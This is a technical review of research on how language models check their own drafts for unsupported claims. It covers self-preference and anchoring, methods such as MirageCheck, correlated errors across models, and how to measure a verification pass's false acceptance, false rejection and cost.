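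For some models, sampling works nearly as well as VeriFY and needs no training. A check based on SelfCheckGPT declined to answer when fewer than half of the further samples agreed with the original answer. With Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA, it gave 74.0% right answers and 11.3% wrong ones, close to VeriFY's 74.3% and 9.7%. It worked badly with Qwen2.5-3B, cutting right answers from 55.5% to 14.8%, compared with 50.0% under VeriFY. This was apparently because the model was poor at judging whether two answers agreed.

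The training examples also have to match what the model knows. When Gemma-2-9B was trained on examples from Qwen2.5-7B, it declined to answer only 1.5% of TriviaQA questions, compared with about 16% when trained on its own examples. Examples from the smaller Gemma-2-2B worked much better than Qwen's, leading it to decline 16.8%. Even a well-trained model has no basis for declining if it gives the same wrong answer both times.

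## Why a model accepts its own errors

A model checking its own draft may accept an error because it lacks the knowledge needed to detect it, because the draft's wording influences the verdict, or because the model favours text it wrote. Lowering the temperature removes none of these causes, and each needs a different remedy.

### Three causes and what would remove them

| Cause | How it leads to a false acceptance | What would remove it |
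|---|---|---|
| Shared ignorance | The checker has the same gap in its knowledge as the writer, or misreads the source in the same way | Evidence that fills the gap, or a model without it |
| Anchoring | Seeing the draft makes the draft's version of the facts more probable | Hiding the draft while the checker looks for the answer |
| Preference for its own text | The checker is more lenient towards its own answers than towards another model's | A different model |

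A model might write that a flood damaged the Harrow Bridge when its source says only that the bridge was "closed for repairs." If the model took that phrase to imply flood damage while writing, it will probably do so again while checking. Another model might accept the flood only because the draft mentions it, or might accept it in its own draft but question it in someone else's.

Hiding the draft helps separate anchoring from ignorance. If the model repeats the error without seeing the draft, anchoring can't be the only cause. A model's preference for its own output is harder to isolate. Researchers can test whether a model accepts its own errors more often than other models' errors, but ignorance can produce the same pattern, because a model's own errors tend to be ones it rates as plausible.

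If ignorance, anchoring or preference has given "supported" the highest score, a lower temperature only makes that verdict more likely.

### The own-error effect in medical image questions

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the own-error effect with questions about medical images. It tested six open-weight vision-language models on five datasets. Each model answered a question, then received the image, the question and its answer in a fresh context and judged whether the answer was correct.

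On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, ranging from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. In 27 of the 30 model-dataset pairs, the model accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than it rejected right ones.

A checker that accepts almost everything would also accept most of its own errors, so this result doesn't show that models accept their own errors more readily than others'. The researchers therefore had every model judge 20,394 wrong answers from all six models, without revealing which model had written them. Their analysis accounted for differences in how lenient the checkers were and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the checker had written it. At those odds ratios, a checker that accepted half of other models' comparable errors would accept about 70% to 90%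 of its own.

Part of the effect is a general preference by models for their own answers. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. They also accepted their own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right answers. The 7.1-point difference suggests an additional effect specific to errors, but it came mainly from three of the six models.

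### Hiding the answer from the checker

Anchoring was strong in at least one model. Jin and colleagues took 255 answers that Phi-4 had accepted and showed it a different answer to each question. It accepted the new one as well in 73.3% of cases. When the two answers were "yes" and "no", it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases.

Hiding the answer removed this influence, but most of the errors remained. When the models answered again without seeing their wrong answers, the new answer was the same as or compatible with the old one in 79.0% of cases. In a separate count of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the new answers were correct. Many of the false acceptances therefore seem to come from shared ignorance, which here includes misreading the image in the same way twice.

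A new answer can expose an error even if it is also wrong, because any disagreement with the old answer can prompt a closer look. But the model repeated so many of its errors that comparing the two answers missed about 90% of wrong answers, more than asking the model whether its answer was correct did.

Having the image also helped less than one might expect. When the researchers replaced each image with a similar one, the models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the correct ones. Some replacements may have shown the same medical finding, so the models were not necessarily ignoring the image. But the small difference between the two rates suggests that their verdicts often did not depend on the detail that made an answer right or wrong.

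### How MirageCheck works

Jin and colleagues developed MirageCheck to make the verdict depend on that detail. It rechecks only the answers that the model has already accepted, and uses the same model throughout:

1. **Contrast.** The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, which produces a rival. A call without the image then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question.
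2. **Measure.** A fresh call receives the image and the neutral question, but neither answer, and records what the image shows.
3. **Bind.** Another call receives this observation and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports. The first answer stands only if this call picks it.

For example, if one answer places a shadow in the left lung and the other places it in the right, the neutral question could be "Which lung contains the shadow?" The second answer determines what to check but doesn't count as evidence against the first.

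The next table compares MirageCheck with a plain check and with self-grounded verification, an earlier method in which the model describes the relevant evidence before it sees the answer. The results are averages across the six models. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures for false acceptance and balanced accuracy.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
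| Plain check | 71.0% | 18.6% |
| Self-grounded verification | 59.4% | 26.1% |
| MirageCheck | 44.8% | 35.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, MirageCheck cuts false acceptance by 14.6 points compared with self-grounded verification. The paper's averages by dataset give a larger cut of 19.4 points, from 58.9% to 39.5%. Both figures should cover the same 30 combinations, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

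The table also shows that MirageCheck rejects many correct claims. Suppose a draft has 90 correct claims and 10 wrong ones, and an editor deletes every claim the checker rejects. At these rates, the plain check would leave about 73 correct claims and 7 wrong ones, while MirageCheck would leave about 58 correct claims and 4 or 5 wrong ones. MirageCheck would remove two or three more errors, but also 15 more correct claims. That could make sense for a medical report, but rarely for a note based on a good source.

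Rejecting more answers and making extra calls do not fully explain MirageCheck's improvement. On one dataset, randomly rejecting as many answers as MirageCheck did lowered balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 55.3%, while MirageCheck raised it to 64.2%. MirageCheck used about nine calls per answer, so the researchers also compared it with a majority vote over nine plain checks at temperature 0. On the cases for which every method gave a verdict, the vote accepted 76% of wrong answers and MirageCheck 56%.

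### Text checked against a source

These results come from image questions and small models, so the rates may not apply to a checker that reads short text. Even among image datasets, the models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 points less often on general ones than on medical ones. A closer test of the two-pass procedure would have several models write notes from the same documents and then judge the unsupported claims in one another's notes.

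The nearest available result comes from *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), in which a model compared article summaries, including some it had written. Its scores for its own summaries were within 1.5 points of the consensus of three other judges, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the test measured which summaries the judge preferred, not whether it accepted unsupported claims. It also tested only one model on its own work and could have missed a small effect.

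A source should reduce shared ignorance but not remove it. The medical images were also a source, and the models often misread them twice. Three plain sentences about a bridge are much easier to read than a scan, but a long contract or technical report might be closer to a scan in difficulty.

### The same error in a user's message and in the model's output

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether a model treats an error differently when it appears to be the model's own. In one condition, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer. In the other, the user's message contained only the question. Tsui inserted the same wrong answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. The error and the surrounding text were otherwise identical, so a model that corrected only the user's version must have had the knowledge to correct both.

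The blind spot is the proportional loss in accuracy:

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its correction rate falls when an error is in its own reply instead of a user message. A model that corrected 80% of errors in user messages and 20% in its own replies would have a blind spot of 75%. The average across 14 models without extended reasoning was 64.5%. The next table gives these models' average accuracy on three sets of questions. The last column shows their accuracy when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

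| Questions | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. "Wait" probably works because similar words often come before corrections in training text. Because every question in the test contained an error, the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

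Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In the ordinary instruction datasets Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However", while two large datasets written by reasoning models had medians of 30 and 170 such words per example. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Models already trained to reason had little or no blind spot, so it should matter less for a current model with reasoning turned on.

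Lowering the temperature did not help. When the error was in the model's reply, average accuracy across the 14 models was 0.7 to 1.6 points lower at T = 0 than at T = 0.6 on the three sets of questions.

This experiment supports making the verification pass a separate call with the draft in the user's message. When one request asks for both the draft and the check, as in Anthropic's sample prompt for retracting claims, the draft stays in the model's own reply. A separate call also avoids the need to add "Wait" to that reply, which requires control over the reply's opening words that many commercial models don't allow.

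The benefit is much smaller for errors that models make naturally. When Tsui put such errors into user messages, three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. On factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 10.8% of its errors and Qwen2.5-7B corrected 5.3%. Tsui didn't explicitly ask the models to check for errors, so they might do better with a good verification prompt. Still, this result, like the medical test, suggests that small models often lack the knowledge to correct their natural errors, wherever those errors appear.

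### Why stronger writers make errors that are harder to catch

Stronger models make fewer errors, but a checking model catches a smaller share of them. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, using greedy decoding for every check. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

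Whether a model accepts its own errors depends on the kinds of error it makes. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes. A strong model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so each later step seems to confirm the last. When a separate model examined the wrong answers, it found fewer obvious mistakes in those written by stronger models.

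In a factual note, the equivalent of a surface error would be dating a bridge's opening to 1931 and its fiftieth anniversary celebration to 1975. A stronger model would be more likely to date the celebration to 1981, which fits the opening date even if the source mentions no celebration. Comparing each claim with the source would catch both errors, while checking for inconsistencies would catch only the first.

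Suppose a weak writer makes 20 errors, of which the checker finds 68%, and a strong writer makes 5, of which it finds 17%. About six errors would remain in the weak writer's text and four in the strong writer's. The strong writer would still be the better choice, but the check would remove less than one of its errors on average.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, found a similar pattern in solutions to very hard mathematics problems. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude's solutions were the weakest, and all three models detected its errors most easily. Gemini detected errors least well in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's. Gemini's result is therefore hard to attribute to self-preference, because its errors may have been the most convincing.

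The checker's ability matters too. The weaker checkers in Pandit and colleagues' tests marked nearly every step correct. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b increased its balanced F1 score from 59.7 to 70.9, while majority votes over up to 16 low-effort runs barely changed it. This score is high only if a checker recognises both right and wrong steps.

### How often different models share errors

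A different model helps only if it tends to be right where the writer is wrong, or at least wrong in a different way. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures these possibilities separately. Joint failure, J, is the probability that both models are wrong when at least one is. Error agreement, E, is the probability that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The probability that they share a wrong answer, given that at least one is wrong, is then:

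C = J × E

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 20 wrong. At least one model is wrong on 28 questions. Both are wrong on 12 of those 28 (J = 43%), and they give the same wrong answer to 9 of those 12 (E = 75%), so they share a wrong answer on 9 of the 28 (C = 32%). If one model checks the other by answering the questions independently, it will repeat 9 of the other's 20 errors and disagree with the remaining 11.

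Different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. Two related Llama models chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with about 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Agreement tended to be higher between models with the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. It was also higher between more accurate models, so pairing a good writer with a good checker can make their errors more alike.

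Models from different companies can also make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. These figures may overstate the problem for a checker, because a surprising event can make every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested models on everyday calculations and found lower correlations between the questions they got right. The highest was 0.65, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had correlations of about 0.38 to 0.54 with most other models. Some of this overlap comes from questions that are hard for every model.

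These figures don't measure how often a checker accepts unsupported claims in text written from a source. Someone choosing a checker can measure this by collecting known errors from the writing model and counting how many each candidate accepts. The most accurate model overall may not catch the most errors.

### Comparing the remedies

The two-pass procedure already gives the checker a fresh context when each pass has its own call. A fresh context can remove the blind spot that Tsui measured, but the models in the medical test still accepted 71.0% of their errors in plain checks, all of which ran in a fresh context. Also hiding the draft while the checker looks for an answer improved some Chain-of-Verification results, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

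Using a different model as the checker can reduce both shared ignorance and self-preference. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) distinguishes checks by the same model, by another model in its family and by a model from a different family. Zhou and colleagues cite concurrent work that found checks across families particularly effective. In the balanced medical test, the checker was 17.6 points less likely to pass other models' wrong answers than its own, but it was also 10.5 points less likely to pass their right answers. A different model may therefore remove more good text as well as more errors. It must also be capable enough to find mistakes, which many of the models in *Hard2Verify* were not.

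Outside evidence is the most direct remedy when a model doesn't know whether a claim is true, provided the evidence settles the claim. Jin and colleagues asked five small models to judge statements about whether a marked area was to the left or right of an image's centre, or above or below it. The models were right 48.3% of the time without help and 57.3% of the time when the prompt included the coordinate that settled the question, so they often failed to use it. With a true but irrelevant coordinate, they were right only 44.3% of the time. The checker should therefore see the passage that bears on the claim, rather than as much material as possible.

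*VeriHarness* (2026) explains why evidence can help even when the same model writes and checks the text. The writer may have had the same documents, but the checker can look up a specific claim. It can also compare several drafts and investigate where they differ.

A question that separates the claim from a rival helps when a checker tends to accept whatever it sees. Removing the Contrast step from MirageCheck raised false acceptance from 53.0% to 72.4% on a subset of one dataset. For the bridge note, the claim might be that a flood caused the closure, and the rival that the source gives no cause beyond repairs. The neutral question would be "What does the source say about why the bridge closed?" A fresh call would answer "for repairs", which supports the rival. If the rival were "planned maintenance" instead, the checker would have to choose between two unsupported claims, so a text version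 should always allow the answer "the source does not settle this".

Code is well suited to checking numbers and quotations because its results don't depend on remembered facts or on who wrote the text. A simple program can confirm that 1931, 212 and 2019 all occur in the source. But it would also accept "The bridge opened in 2019", because the source contains that year, so the model still has to check what each number refers to. The program can also calculate totals and differences from figures the model extracts.

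The program can check quotations in a similar way. The checker copies the source words behind each "supported" verdict, and the program rejects the verdict if those words don't appear in the source. This catches invented evidence but not weak evidence. In the flood example, a checker could quote "closed for repairs in 2019", which appears in the source but doesn't establish the cause. Whether those five words support the claim is a narrower question, and easier to give to a different model or a person.

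It makes sense for the two-pass procedure to start with code and a direct comparison with the relevant passage, since both take little compute and are easy to inspect. A different model or a rival question is more useful for claims that remain doubtful. Using either on every claim would take more compute and could remove many correct details.

### When self-checking fixes more than it breaks

The own-error effect doesn't make every self-check harmful. Pandit and colleagues found that each of the three models they tested, on most problems, judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly.

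If a checker accepted every step, the share of steps it judged correctly would equal the share the writer got right. The checker's share can be higher only if it rejects more wrong steps than right ones. An editor that deleted every rejected step would then remove more errors than correct steps. Deletion alone can often fix a faulty detail in a descriptive note, though not a faulty step in a mathematical proof.

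This result was easier to achieve because 42% of the steps in the drafts were wrong. With fewer errors to find, the same checker could remove more correct steps than wrong ones. The models also used extended reasoning, unlike the 14 models with the large blind spot.

Self-checking can do more harm when a model repeatedly rewrites its answers. In the medical test, Jin and colleagues gave each model its own verdict and explanation as feedback over five rounds. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with the plain check. With MirageCheck it stayed at 41.3%, so the better check prevented the decline but didn't meaningfully improve accuracy.

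Models correct their errors better when they have reliable information about which answers are wrong. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models reason in separate steps, find the first faulty step and resume from the step before it. When an outside check that had the right answers identified the wrong ones, the method produced gains of 15% to 31%. Without that help, it matched or outperformed other self-correction methods, including Chain-of-Verification. The researchers identify failures in verification as a major obstacle, which suggests that models can often repair an error once they know it is there.

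Training can improve the check. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after training on that task, and also became better at judging other models' solutions. These were reasoning problems, where a model can often test an answer by working through it again. It can't check an invented name such as Mayor Ellis that way, so a better-trained checker would still need the source.

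## Measuring whether the second pass helped

A verification pass can lower the share of unsupported claims and still do harm by deleting supported ones. Measuring whether the pass helped requires counting both the supported and unsupported claims it deleted, and a person or system other than the checker that made the edits should do the counting.

### What to count

Suppose a set of drafts contains 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported. The checker catches 60% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 5% of the supported ones, and the editor deletes everything the checker rejects. The table compares this case with one where only 10 of the 1,000 claims are unsupported.

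| Quantity | 100 unsupported claims | 10 unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 40% | 40% |
| False rejection rate | 5% | 5% |
| Unsupported claims deleted | 60 | 6 |
| Supported claims deleted | 45 | 49.5 |
| Share of deletions that hit supported claims | 43% | 89% |
| Share of claims unsupported, before and after | 10%, then 4.5% | 1%, then 0.4% |
| Supported claims kept | 95% | 95% |

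The checker performs equally well in both columns, but in the second, most of the claims it deletes are supported. If it catches a share r of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects a share f of supported ones, most of its deletions are supported claims whenever the unsupported share of the draft is below f / (f + r), which here is 0.05 / 0.65, or about 7.7%.

The share of texts with no unsupported claims is also worth reporting, since one invented detail can spoil a text. If each text has 20 claims and errors are independent, about 12% of the drafts in the first column would have no unsupported claims before the check and 44% afterwards.

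*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) points out that how a splitter divides a text determines the denominator of any claim-level score, so the measurements before and after the second pass need the same splitter.

The before-and-after comparison should also cover diversity, measured for example as the proportion of four-token sequences that are distinct across all the drafts. Some of the lost variety will have been worthless. If 100 notes about the Harrow Bridge name 40 different mayors, deleting the names makes the notes more alike but better. Comparing edited high-temperature drafts with edited low-temperature ones is more useful. If the first group is no more varied than the second, the high temperature added no variety that survived editing.

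### A real case with few errors

Peer reviews of scientific papers show how much the false rejection rate matters when errors are rare. In *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), two experts compared 1,161 reviews from a machine-learning conference with the papers under review and found factual errors in 20 reviews, or 1.7%. The researchers then ran several models on the same reviews.

| Model | Reviews with errors flagged | Sound reviews flagged |
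|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 of 20 | 376 of 1,141 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained for the task | 20 of 20 | 252 of 1,141 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 of 20 | 3 of 1,141 |

About 93% of the trained Qwen model's flags were wrong, compared with 15% of Claude's. Lin and colleagues treat the share of errors found as the main measure and suggest using their detector as a first screen, with a person or stronger model making the final decision. That is reasonable when someone reads the flagged reviews. An editor that automatically deletes flagged text would do much better with Claude, even though Claude missed three errors.

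### Why the checker can't score its own edits

If the checker in the first column of the worked example rereads the edited text at T = 0, it will probably accept every remaining claim, because it accepted them all the first time. The measured share of unsupported claims would then fall from 10.5% to zero, while the true share fell from 10% to 4.5%.

A judge similar to the detector it scores may overstate that detector's accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on TRIVIA+, a set of answers that models wrote from supplied documents. One detector used the same model and most of the same prompt as the judge, with three worked examples added. Its F1 score was 0.929 against that judge's labels but 0.692 against human labels. A detector built on a different model scored 0.708 and 0.663. The first detector's lead was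 therefore about 0.22 on the judge's labels but only 0.03 on the human ones, probably because of the shared model and prompt. Using the writer's own model as the judge also risks the own-error effect.

### A study of automated document rewriting

Even a simple program can score its own edits by accident. Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, tested a system that rewrites résumés to suit job advertisements. A model doing this may add a tool that didn't exist when the person held the job, or swap Amazon's cloud services for Microsoft's because the advertisement mentions them. The system has five layers of defence:

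1. The prompt gives the release dates of technologies and tells the model to keep them out of earlier jobs.
2. A program searches each rewritten job for the names of 257 cloud services. If a new provider has appeared, the program restores the original text and the system tries again.
3. A program counts jobs and bullet points, and rejects a rewrite that drops a job or more than one bullet point from any job.
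4. The prompt forbids inventing employers or changing details such as qualifications.
5. A second instance of a language model compares the rewrite with the original and accepts or rejects it.

The fifth layer is the closest to a verification pass, although it judges the whole rewrite instead of single claims. Indukuri and Agrawal first had the model also check its own output for foreign cloud services. This worked, but the extra calls added delay and cost, so they replaced it with the program in layer 2.

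The experiment used GPT-4.1-nano on 25 invented résumés, with job advertisements designed to provoke errors. Four programs counted anachronisms, new cloud providers, lost bullet points, and changed employers or job titles. The table shows the average number of incidents per résumé, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Temperature | No defences | All five layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.48 (3.84) | 0.12 (0.33) |
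| 0.3 | 2.12 (2.89) | 0.16 (0.46) |
| 0.7 | 1.72 (2.91) | 0.16 (0.37) |
| 1.0 | 1.80 (3.63) | 0.24 (0.43) |

As temperature increased, incidents fell without defences and rose with them, but neither trend is reliable. Every standard deviation is larger than its mean, and the apparent doubling from 0.12 to 0.24 incidents per résumé is a rise from three incidents to six across 25 résumés. Anachronisms, which went from one to four, account for the whole rise. In one, at T = 1, the model gave a bank analyst experience with vector databases in a job that ended in 2019.

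The large gap between the two columns is also misleading. Of the 62 incidents at T = 0 without defences, 55 were new cloud providers. Layer 2 had already reversed every such case it could detect, and the program that counted them used the same function, so the count with all layers active had to be zero. Indukuri and Agrawal acknowledge this and mark the affected figures. Excluding the cloud-provider incidents, the defences reduced the total from 7 to 3 at T = 0 (57%) and from 9 to 6 at T = 1 (33%), compared with reductions of 95% and 87% in the full counts.

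In the clearest result, the programs found no incidents of any kind when the fourth layer's prompt rules were used alone at a temperature of 0. Layer 2 was switched off, so this time the cloud-provider count was independent. The rules had prevented 55 incidents without a second pass. Indukuri and Agrawal didn't test the rules alone at higher temperatures, so the rules may work less well for varied drafts. Still, a fair test of a verification pass should start from drafts written with good instructions, or the pass will get credit for removing errors that a better prompt would have prevented.

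### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Labelling claims by hand is slow, so many test sets use planted errors, whose positions are already known. A tester could take a hundred accurate notes like the bridge note, change "1931" to "1941" in each, and count how many of the changes the checker catches. That would measure false acceptance for altered dates, but high-temperature drafts may more often add a detail, such as a mayor, than alter one.

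Belikova and Rykov distinguish three kinds of test set. Natural sets contain errors that models made during ordinary use. Semi-natural sets contain errors that models made under conditions that make errors likely, such as answering questions without the necessary documents. Synthetic sets contain planted errors, and a detector's results on them may not carry over to natural sets.

Detectors can score much higher on planted errors than on natural ones. Chen and colleagues trained a detector that scored an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, whose wrong answers came from a model told to produce them. When trained and tested on natural errors, it scored 0.671 on one set and 0.663 on another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge without task-specific training, fell less, from 0.825 to 0.617 and 0.694. A high F1 is easier to reach on HaluEval because half its answers contained errors, compared with about a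 third or fewer in the natural sets. But the trained detector's accuracy also fell, from 99.6% to 87.4% and 72.7%. On HaluEval, it had probably learned to recognise the style of the planted answers.

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tried to plant more realistic errors. Their test set, HALUCHECK, has about 42,000 pairs of sound and altered examples in English and Chinese. Three language models altered encyclopedia passages and answers to factual questions by attaching facts to the wrong subject, changing numbers or adding invented details. Some changes were much subtler than others. The models also altered records of AI agents using tools. The researchers kept an example only if all three models rated it highly. A separate language model found the altered English passages only slightly less predictable than the originals, so awkward wording should rarely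 reveal the errors.

Fourteen models then looked for the errors at a temperature of 0, without a source. The table shows results for four of them on the English passages and answers about real subjects. "Uncertain" earned half a point, so a model that always gave that answer would score 50%.

| Model | Accuracy | Answered "uncertain" | F1 for locating the error | Located errors corrected properly |
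|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 16.6% | 73.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 15.8% | 42.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65.3% | 55.6% | 42.6% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8% | 1.6% | 23.7% | 21.1% |

Locating the wrong words was harder than noticing that something was wrong, and an editor needs to do both. GPT-5 Mini was right about 84% of the time when it gave a definite answer, which the half point obscures. It could therefore suit an editor that sends uncertain claims to a person.

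To see whether the results held for natural errors, Qiu and colleagues ran the same models on other test sets. For English text, the correlation between a model's accuracy on HALUCHECK and on natural errors was 0.95. For the agent records it was only 0.17, although the models' recall still correlated well. Planted errors therefore seem good enough for choosing between checkers of short factual text. They don't show how many natural errors a checker will miss, because a test can rank checkers correctly and still overestimate how well they all perform.

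Training on planted errors has had mixed results. Two Qwen models trained on HALUCHECK got better at HALUCHECK and at an outside test in Chinese, but worse at outside tests in English and on agent records. The English test also used planted errors, so the training didn't carry over even to errors planted in a different way. But the Qwen model that found all 20 faulty peer reviews was trained only on planted errors, and the training cut its false alarms from 337 to 252. Anyone measuring a second pass should use planted errors to compare versions of the checker quickly, then estimate the final rates from real drafts.

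### How well automatic judges agree with people

Real drafts need labels, and a language model can provide them cheaply if it agrees with people. Simple agreement can look better than it is. If 90% of claims are supported, a judge that accepts everything agrees with a perfect human labeller 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. The judge that accepts everything gets a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

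In some tests, recent judges agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other. In *CrossHallu*, a 2026 study of hallucination signals across languages, GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 91.1% of 180 answers (kappa 0.82). For medical questions about images, *ClinHallu* (2026) reports 90% to 94% agreement between its judge and two people with medical backgrounds, who agreed with each other on 91% to 96% of labels.

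The instructions given to a judge model can matter more than the choice of model. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), one person labelled 900 answers to general questions as factually correct or not. A second person labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed with a kappa of 0.81. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, four judge models from OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the first person with kappas of 0.60 to 0.78.

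When the prompt instead asked whether a short reference answer supported the response, GPT-5.4's kappa fell to between 0.02 and 0.31. Of one model's 147 correct answers, GPT-5.4 marked 144 as hallucinated, usually because they included true details that the reference lacked. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa changed little, at 0.69 to 0.74. GPT-5.4 was testing faithfulness to the reference, while the person had tested factuality, so its labels weren't necessarily wrong. Faithfulness is usually the right test for notes written from a source, but the people and the judge both need to use it.

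Even a judge with high agreement can distort the result. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini agreed with human labels on 95.3% of answers in a test of common misconceptions. It missed only 0.46% of wrong answers but rejected 8.5% of correct ones. A judge with those rates would put the unsupported share in the worked example at 17.6% before the edit and 12.6% after it, when the true figures are 10% and 4.5%. If m is the share of unsupported claims the judge misses and a is the share of supported claims it rejects, the correction is:

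True share = (measured share − a) / (1 − m − a)

This recovers the 10% and the 4.5%, provided m and a are the same before and after the edit. They may not be, because the second pass tends to remove the obvious errors and leave the harder ones. It is safer to have people label a sample from each version, and to calculate the judge's rates separately for each.

People make mistakes too, especially with long sources. Chen and colleagues found that their trained annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% when two agreed. The Claude judge was 74.9% accurate on the same test set. Its F1 fell from 0.722 with medium-length sources to 0.621 with sources over 5,000 characters.

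People also tend to overlook a single error when they label a whole text. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) examined summaries that people had labelled faithful in four test sets. Five language models all rejected at least one sentence in 2% to 40% of these summaries, depending on the set. A reviewer checked 78 of the rejected sentences against the sources and found 61 unsupported. The models had error rates of 10% to 29% per sentence, but the result is a good reason to have people label one claim at a time.

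### An experiment that would separate the parts

The two-pass procedure changes several things at once, so comparing its output with a raw draft can't show which change helped. A better experiment would separately vary the drafting temperature, whether the draft is checked, the checker's temperature, and whether the same model writes and checks.

1. Take two models and a set of sources. Each model writes one high-temperature and one low-temperature draft from each source, with the same careful instructions.
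2. Keep an unedited copy of each draft. Then have both models check it, each at a high and a low temperature, and apply the same editing rules every time. This gives five versions of each draft and twenty texts per source.
3. Have two people judge each claim against the source without knowing which model wrote it, which version it came from or what the checker decided. A third person settles disagreements.
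4. Compare false acceptance, false rejection, supported claims kept and diversity across the versions.

Both models need to write text and check it. If one model wrote everything, the other might get better results as a checker only because it was the stronger model. Running the high-temperature checks several times would show how much their verdicts vary. A version with as many claims deleted at random as the checker removed would also help, since deleting claims can reduce the number of errors however they are chosen.

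A claim that appears unchanged in several of the twenty texts for each source needs only one label, so people mainly have to judge the four drafts and any sentences that an editor rewrote. They should also read some of the edited texts in full, to catch deletions that make a true sentence misleading.

Smaller effects take more texts to detect. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level requires about 350 claims per version if the rates of unsupported claims are 10% and 4.5%. If the rates are 6% and 4.5%, a difference that might come from the checker's temperature, it requires about 3,500. These numbers rise because errors in the same text tend to occur together, but comparing versions of the same draft lowers them.

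Existing studies cover parts of this design. Indukuri and Agrawal varied the temperature with and without defences, but they didn't vary the checker's temperature separately, and they used programs for the scoring. Yao and colleagues compared a single check at T = 0 with a vote at T = 1 on model-written news. Jin and colleagues compared how models judged their own errors about medical images with how they judged other models' errors. It is unclear whether anyone has run the full experiment.

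### Cost per text

The cost of a check depends mostly on how often the checker has to read the source. Suppose the source has 2,000 tokens, the draft has 300 tokens and 20 claims, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token. The next table shows each cost as a multiple of the cost of writing the draft, assuming about 600 output tokens for a check in one prompt and, for the other methods, 400 output tokens for splitting the draft plus 10 for each verdict.

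| Method | Cost of the check |
|---|---|
| One prompt for all claims | 1.5 times the draft |
| A separate call for each claim, with the whole source | 12.5 times the draft |
| A separate call for each claim, with a 200-token passage | 2.2 times the draft |

The last figure leaves out the cost of finding the right passage, and discounts for repeated input could make the second figure much lower. Retries also add to the cost. The résumé system allows three failed attempts before it falls back on the original text, so an average cost should include the texts that needed retries.

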